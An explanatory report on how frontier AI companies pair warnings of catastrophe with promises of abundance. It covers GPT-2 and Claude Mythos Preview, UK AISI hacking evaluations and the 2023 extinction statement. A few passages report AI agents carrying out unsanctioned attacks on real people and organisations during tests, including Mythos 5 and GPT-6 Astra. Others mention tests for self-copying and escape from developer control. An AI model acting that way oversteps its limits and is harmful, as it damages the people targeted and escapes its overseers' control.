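# Catastrophe and abundance in AI companies' public communication about frontier models

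## What AI companies say about their own technology, and to whom

A handful of companies build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Their executives say the technology could kill everyone. They also say it could cure most diseases and make goods so cheap that scarcity ends. These claims are hard to reconcile, but the same company often makes both, and sometimes the same person does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and has said that if it doesn't, things will go "really, really great". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported both remarks in 2024.

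In October 2026 Anthropic described both great benefits and catastrophic risks from AI in its prospectus, the legal document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quoted the company's hope of "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies don't usually warn that their own product could cause human extinction. Observers attribute the practice of making both claims to marketing, policy strategy or sincere belief, and judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of who is speaking, to whom, and in what kind of document.

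### Two framings

In 1993 Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave a widely used definition of framing, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, or "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences". A writer can do this through placement, repetition, or linking the subject to a familiar symbol. Framing also draws attention away from what the writer left out, so it can mislead without any false sentences.

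Catastrophe framing presents AI chiefly through the large-scale harm it could do, up to human extinction. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence also names pandemics and nuclear war, which are familiar symbols in Entman's sense. Abundance framing presents AI chiefly through the cures, wealth or freedom from work it could bring. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests* quotes a mild example from Anthropic's prospectus, which describes AI as a "powerful lever for economic growth". The strongest versions promise post-scarcity, an economy in which most goods and services cost almost nothing.

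Entman describes framing as defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. In the catastrophe frame, the problem is a system that people cannot control or that some of them will misuse, and the cause is a race to build machines whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Caution is the virtue, and the remedies range from safety research to regulation to a slowdown. In the abundance frame, the problem is disease and poverty, and the cause is a shortage of intelligence to apply to them. Delay is the moral failing, and the remedy is to build more and deploy faster.

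Both framings assume that AI will be enormously powerful. Scott Rosenberg, who edits technology coverage at Axios, pointed out that this assumption is also self-serving because it puts the builders' work "at the center of the universe". Many serious views fit neither framing. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford has stressed misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy, which are problems at ordinary levels of capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a "normal technology" that spreads through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Turner sometimes finds that argument persuasive, and he complains that Anthropic is selling investors something else entirely in the prospectus.

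### Three terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Anthropic's phrase "catastrophic or existential" therefore covers two sizes of disaster.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) used chess to explain the worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice would struggle to spot a grandmaster's. People checking the work of a system much cleverer than themselves would be in the novice's position, and might not notice in time if its goals conflicted with theirs.

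The third term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI systems designing and training their successors with little human involvement. Each generation would speed up work on the next, which is one way AI might go quickly from human level to superintelligence. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that such feedback loops could make the transition "especially swift". The company warned in its prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that a model could pass its flaws on to later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for anyone to test them properly. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. The catastrophe and abundance framings describe the same mechanism here, because if AI research sped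 up enough to produce cures in years instead of decades, there would also be less time to catch mistakes.

### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wrote in one sentence of the launch announcement that it was "hard to fathom" how much good human-level AI could do, and "equally hard to imagine" how much harm would follow if people built it badly or misused it (OpenAI, 2015). Musk had already called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat to mankind", as Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) recalled in its report on the launch.

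The word "safely" has since disappeared from that announcement. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted OpenAI as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". A later copy on OpenAI's own site ends at "as possible". An editor may simply have tidied the clumsy original phrase, so the change may not mean much.

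Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a rival with more emphasis on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it is legally obliged to balance shareholders' interests with "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The company says it exists because of AI's dangers. Its founders wrote in 2023 that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well".

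Why then build the thing at all? Anthropic's answer has several parts:

- Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers need access to such systems to study them.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic conceded that safety-minded research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It also said that in a "pessimistic scenario", where the safety problem proves unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". Anthropic thus made public warning part of its job when it was only beginning to offer Claude to the public. This is consistent with sincere belief, though a company could also give itself such a role because the role is attractive.

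Only Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI publicly gave the danger of AI as a reason for their founding. The other four have different origins. Google DeepMind grew out of a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and is led by Demis Hassabis, one of the laboratory's founders. The founders talked about the risks of AI early on, but the laboratory's declared purpose was to "solve intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft, a software company that has invested billions in OpenAI, were already very large companies when they turned to frontier AI. Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023, and it has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Its announced aim was to understand the universe, although Musk has also argued that a truth-seeking AI would be safer.

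### Audiences and channels

What a company gains from either framing depends on who is listening.

| Audience | What it can give the company | Main channels |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Revenue, and practical experience of how people use the models | Model launches, safety reports |
| Investors | Money for chips and data centres | Securities filings, executive essays |
| Governments | Contracts, and rules that help or hinder | Testimony, safety reports, executive essays |
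| Recruits | Scarce research skill | Founding statements, executive essays, published research |

AI companies have addressed potential recruits from the start. In 2015, OpenAI's founders described their non-profit structure and their goal, then added: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." They had $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, so they needed researchers more than money. Eleven years later, Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that devotion to the mission is a competitive advantage because it attracts talented staff, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put the market's expectation for Anthropic's share sale at about $100 billion, compared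 with the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015.

Apart from paying customers, the general public gives an AI company little directly. But voters put pressure on governments, and by September 2026 the companies were worried about them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described laboratories in "full panic" over public dislike of AI and data centres, and explained why neither of their pitches works well. People told that today's AI will transform their lives compare that claim with their own experience of a slightly better search engine. People told that tomorrow's AI could be overwhelmingly powerful ask why the company is racing to build it. In the companies' defence, the column accepted that their staff work with unreleased models and early training data and so may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet see, though outsiders also cannot check those warnings at the time.

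The consequences of a careless statement depend on where a company makes it. An executive who publishes an essay risks embarrassment, while a witness who knowingly misleads a legislature may commit a crime. Companies usually publish a safety report, often called a "system card", alongside a new model. It describes specific tests, some of which outsiders with access to the model can try to repeat. A company can be sued if its securities filing leaves out a material danger, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, whatever the executives believe. Securities law also restricts what a company may say around a share sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it wrote about share numbers, prices and market conditions and did not mention cures or extinction. In October it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times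 columnist's questions, citing the rules on quiet periods.

What a company writes for one audience also reaches others. Journalists read the October prospectus within hours and reframed it. LBC put the cure for cancer in its headline, and Fortune put human extinction in the headline of Nolan's article. Specialists also disagreed about the document. Nolan thought it contained "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, while thezvi thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They were judging it by different standards, since it is startling compared with other companies' prospectuses but restrained compared with what Anthropic tells other audiences.

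### A decade of OpenAI's public language

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted the words OpenAI uses, whereas most discussion of company rhetoric relies on selected quotations. They gathered 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025: 424 articles from its website and 30 papers and reports that mention ethics. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to cluster recurring two- and three-word phrases by meaning, and labelled the clusters by hand. Finally, they read the passages containing "ethics" or a variant of it.

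Safety and risk dominate the website. The table shows the number of mentions in its articles for selected years.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Benefit humanity | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In AI, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain any form of the word "ethics", and the article that uses it most does so because a newly hired executive had been chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber.

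These are raw counts, so some of the increase after 2022 may only reflect a company publishing more. Comparing words within one year avoids that problem. In 2024, OpenAI used some form of "safe" about 38 times for every mention of benefiting humanity. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. Mentions of "policy" rose to 143 in 2017 because of the word's technical meaning in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

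A similar caution applies to "safety", because not all 687 mentions are catastrophe framing. Wilfley and colleagues found the word in phrases such as "safety bounty", "safety testing" and "safety security committee". A company uses these terms in managing its products, and much of this language reads as reassurance. The nine concepts that the study tabulates in full also don't include cures, prosperity or growth, so the table can't show whether OpenAI talked more about catastrophe or abundance.

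The study does offer some evidence that OpenAI's vocabulary varies with its audience. Some form of the word "ethics" appears in 17.2% of 180 OpenAI papers and reports, compared with 3.8% of web articles. Part of the difference is probably due to length, since longer texts are more likely to contain any given word and papers are longer than web posts. But two of the three papers that use the word most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, which suggests that the company adapts its language to academics.

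Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, using moral language to benefit its reputation rather than as a binding constraint. Their counts support a narrower claim, that OpenAI talks about safety and risk but hardly ever mentions justice or ethics by name. The counts don't show whether OpenAI's conduct matched its words, a comparison the researchers leave to future work.

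### The main cases by date

- **February 2019:** OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text generator.
- **May 2023:** Heads of AI companies sign the statement on extinction.
- **Mostly from 2024 on:** Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg set out visions of abundance.
- **From May 2025:** Amodei warns of large job losses, and Musk and OpenAI put forward ideas for sharing the wealth.
- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview.
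- **June 2026:** SpaceX, with xAI inside it, sells shares to the public.
- **August and September 2026:** Companies pause some training, and warnings come from executives and staff.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files its prospectus publicly.

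## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In two well-known cases, an AI company announced a new model and said in the same announcement that it would not release it to the public. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Critics accused both companies of using fear as advertising. These cases are easier to judge than most catastrophe framing because outsiders can test claims about what an existing model can do, while nobody can test a forecast of extinction in the same way.

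### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the words before it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could write a page or more of coherent prose on a topic of the user's choosing. But it sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on subjects that were common in its training text, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time.

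OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version with 117 million parameters. OpenAI said it withheld the rest because it was concerned that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI described fairly modest dangers and did not mention extinction. Nor did it use the phrase "too dangerous", though people often remember it as having done so. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, so withholding it could achieve only a delay.

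Still, the announcement was good publicity. It opened with the model's record scores on language tests, showed samples that the researchers had picked by hand (disclosed in a footnote), and ended with a notice that OpenAI was hiring. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a day later that academics who worked on language processing were mostly negative, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention.

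Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, made the sharpest version of this complaint in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. He thought the work was good, but argued that by withholding the model, OpenAI made it look more impressive than it was, stopped anyone from replicating it, and got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, called this the "opposite of open". Riedl's point about replication is the strongest, because it is hard to disprove a company's warnings about a model when the company controls all access to it.

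OpenAI then let the model out in stages, each time making a larger version available to everyone.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 117 million |
| May | 345 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions of GPT-2, and they studied what people could do with them. Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Delaying the release was already becoming less useful by August. OpenAI reported that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

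When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no instances of this. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting the model to write propaganda for four extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

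It's hard to say from this whether the caution was justified. For most of those nine months the public had only the weaker versions, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove that the full model would have been harmless in February. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. But its measurements suggest that holding back the full model achieved little. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

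GPT-2 is very weak by 2026 standards, and even if the alarm about it was false, that isn't evidence of how dangerous its successors are. The episode mattered mainly as a precedent, which critics brought up again seven years later.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The facts fit both a sceptic's view that they were repeating a technique that had worked for them and a defender's view that they had worried about the same problem for years.

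The danger was more specific than with GPT-2. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" flaws, which the software's developers didn't know about. Some were in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in a widely used video program for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and had worked out ways to exploit many of them. It warned that if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

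Anthropic therefore gave access to the model only through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers cannot exploit a software flaw once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Anthropic reasoned that if defenders got a powerful tool for finding flaws some months before attackers did, they could use the time to fix them. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

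Anthropic also tried to make its claims checkable, while OpenAI had offered nothing comparable in 2019. It publicly described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a description of the flaw but doesn't reveal it. Once a fix exists, Anthropic can publish the full description, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash, which would confirm that the company already had the description in April.

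Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily, and in the model's system card it attributed the decision to the "large increase in capabilities". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quoted the card as saying that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. This could mean that Anthropic went further than its rules required, or that the rules were too weak to require withholding a model that the company itself didn't want to release. The commenter was replying to someone who held the second view.

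Anthropic's launch materials for Claude Mythos Preview had something for customers, investors and governments. They included what the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called a "slick video", in a column published in The Straits Times as *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. On the launch page, Anthropic claimed the highest scores of any model yet developed on a range of coding tests and argued that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

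The name also attracted criticism. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "mythos" is Greek for an utterance or narrative, the system of stories through which civilisations made sense of the world. The technology writer Om Malik responded in On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) that a mythos is "a story you receive rather than verify", which he considered an odd choice for a company that claims to tell the truth about what it builds. His criticism of the branding is fair, but it overlooks the hashes, and outside organisations soon began verifying parts of Anthropic's account.

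### "Fear-based marketing"

Two weeks after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". On a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance, he compared the company to someone who announces "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head", and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The quotations are from Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

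The $100 million in the joke was the value of the free use that Anthropic was offering, not a price. But once the free credits ran out, participants would pay Anthropic $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. They could buy this access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners. Olson added that Anthropic was preparing for what it hoped would be a very successful share sale.

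Altman's more serious charge was that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian report in HotNews.ro that relays Business Insider, gives the fuller account. He granted that some of these people's safety concerns are legitimate, but said that if you want only your own company to control AI because only you are trustworthy, fear is probably the most effective way to justify it. He said OpenAI would lean towards wider releases, but conceded that some very dangerous models would have to be released differently. Altman competes directly with Anthropic and has his own reasons to play down its model.

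Anthropic in effect answered Altman, without mentioning him, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its 2 June report on the programme. The company said it wanted Mythos-level abilities in general use as soon as it could release them safely, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools available. It was adding about 150 organisations to the programme in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards against misuse. On this account, Anthropic was using a short lead to help defenders and did not expect to be able to keep the technology to itself.

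That's a reasonable reply about control, but it mostly doesn't answer the marketing charge, since a company can plan a wide release and still profit from the mystique of a narrow one. In the same update, Anthropic mentioned Claude Security, a new product that uses its publicly available models to scan customers' code for flaws. Anthropic was warning about insecure software while selling a remedy for it. Whether that is cynical depends a lot on whether the warning was accurate.

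### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It builds practice networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. One, called "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

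Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports these results, along with a 73% success rate on a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025.

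AISI noted that the model began with access to a network that nobody was defending, and that it was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once inside them. That danger was real, since many systems are weakly defended. But AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and had not shown that it could bring down a bank or a power grid.

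In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. But by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first score.

This undercut the idea that Anthropic had something unique. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026), published on 5 May, less than a month after the announcement, recalled that Anthropic had estimated at the launch that a rival would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above that trend. So the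 danger Anthropic described was common to a generation of models, and Anthropic's was slightly earlier.

It is hard to tell how much earlier from ten attempts per model. A difference between six successes and three could easily be luck, since a standard exact test gives two equally capable models a more than one in three chance of a gap at least that large.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, used much more data. It combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing partners received was clearly stronger. People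 who said that Anthropic's model was nothing special weren't necessarily wrong, because they were often looking at results for the early version.

Epoch AI also separated two skills that Anthropic had put together in its announcement. One is finding a flaw, and the other is exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. The evidence for a big jump in exploiting flaws was strong. For finding them it was much more mixed:

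- Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.
- But Anthropic had just paid for a huge search. With up to $100 million of free use on offer, older models might have found many of the same flaws.
- A security start-up called AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.
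- In curl, a code library that experts and other AI tools had already examined very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was any better than earlier tools.

Curl is a hard test because it may have had few flaws left to find. Other users were more impressed. The browser maker Mozilla rated the model on par with elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage in this area was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves a lot of human time. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that releasing them widely would force developers to fix flaws much faster or suffer more successful attacks.

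Sceptics also pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. But, as Axios noted, OpenAI had put strict limits on the public version, and only vetted defenders could get one with fewer limits. The public never had unrestricted use of either model, so the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

### Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When a Fable 5 user asks about a sensitive security topic, the system passes the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

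Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June is compatible with its statement a week earlier that no AI developer, to its knowledge, had yet built the "highly robust safeguards" that a general release of Mythos-level hacking abilities would need. Anthropic had described the difficulty as building safeguards precise enough to block attackers while still helping defenders, and Fable 5 mostly avoids that problem by denying its best hacking skills to everyone. The release also broke no promise, because Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale. But it shows that "withheld" meant something narrower than many of the headlines had implied. The timing still looks awkward, and a critic could say that the danger went away as soon as there was something to sell. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* gives the price for developers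 as $10 and $50 per million tokens.

After the launch, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was widening access again through a three-tier scheme that lets security professionals apply for its most capable models with fewer restrictions. AISI had meanwhile disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations during one of its tests. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack of this kind.

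OpenAI moved towards the practice Altman had mocked. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version that OpenAI began rolling out two days later refuses advanced hacking requests. Incidents involving its own agents over the summer had given OpenAI reasons for caution. At the end of September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

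Altman had acknowledged in April that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, and OpenAI gave ordinary customers most of Astra, whereas Anthropic had given them none of Mythos Preview. Both facts weaken the charge of hypocrisy. Astra's release was closer to that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where the public also gets a limited version and vetted users get the rest. The two companies ended up with much the same policy. It is harder to believe that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview purely for effect when Altman, its loudest critic, did something similar with a comparable model. The similarity doesn't show how either company weighed safety against publicity.

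### Comparing the two cases

Anthropic could hardly have described the danger of Mythos Preview without advertising it, because both attackers and people with software to protect would want a model that can find a flaw experts missed for 27 years. The warning could therefore be true even if the "fear-based marketing" charge is entirely correct about the commercial benefit. AISI's results support the warning, but they don't show that Anthropic ignored sales when it chose the video and the name.

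The main change between 2019 and 2026 was better checking of the companies' claims. In February 2019 the public had samples selected by OpenAI and a small model that lacked the abilities in question. Outside researchers studied the larger versions over several months, but they did so as OpenAI's partners and had no established scale for measuring how dangerous a text generator was. By 2026 AISI had three years of results from earlier models and could test Anthropic's model and a competitor's on the same simulated network. Outsiders could therefore confirm that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack by itself, and see that Anthropic had overestimated its lead.

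Even so, the checking wasn't fully independent, because AISI can only test what a company gives it. The version it tested first was weaker than the one Glasswing partners were using. Most commentators had no access to the model. Olson wrote in April that it was difficult to judge whether Anthropic was scaremongering "with no insight into the model itself", and Riedl had made a similar complaint about GPT-2.

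The benefits of withholding the models can be judged separately from the truth of the warnings. Withholding GPT-2 had little apparent benefit beyond some useful research on detecting machine-written text. Glasswing achieved more. According to Anthropic, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But flaws must be fixed before anyone is protected, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find.

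## The 2023 extinction statement and the dispute over regulation

In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies warned about systems that didn't exist yet, and OpenAI asked governments to regulate them. Critics replied that the proposed rules would mainly burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Outsiders couldn't test these warnings the way they later tested Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, but they can compare the companies' 2023 requests with their actions once legislators started writing rules.

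### Two weeks in May 2023

Sam Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee on 16 May. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement, suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed:

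- a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
- safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control
- audits by independent experts.

Altman said he didn't want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects, so the licence would apply only above a threshold. He said the threshold would be easiest to set by the computing power used in training, but he preferred to set it by what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. He added that the models of the time didn't need a licensing agency.

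Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with him. She told the senators that they didn't need a new agency, and that rules should cover particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Altman said less about catastrophe that day than the senators did. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

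Six days later, Altman and two of his co-founders addressed existential risk directly in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies could deploy their systems. They also raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. They wanted no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for systems below a capability threshold, and thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. This approach would have exempted OpenAI's own products, including GPT-4.

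The extinction statement followed on 30 May, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive didn't.

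Meta was the main company missing from the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that "Leaders from Meta have not signed", but not whether anyone there had been asked. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote the same day that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet.

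The Los Angeles Times (2023) immediately asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, and other critics said that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Commercial motives could explain why executives signed, but not why most of the academics did. Many signatories had no company to promote, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics and nuclear weapons. The one-sentence statement also left open what governments should do and did not mention licences.

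### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of the AI companies apply his idea in three steps:

1. If AI could kill everyone, governments can't let just anyone build it, so they should require a licence.
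2. To get a licence, a developer must pay for tests, auditors, security staff and lawyers. These are largely fixed costs, meaning that they don't depend much on how many customers the developer has.
3. A large company can spread a fixed cost over a lot of revenue, and a small one can't. The licence therefore protects the companies that are already ahead.

Suppose that compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. The figures below are invented.

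| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Small | $40 million | $20 million | 50% |

Both developers pay the same amount, but the small one pays a share of its revenue 500 times larger. The large developer might be willing to pay 0.1% of its revenue to get rid of a competitor.

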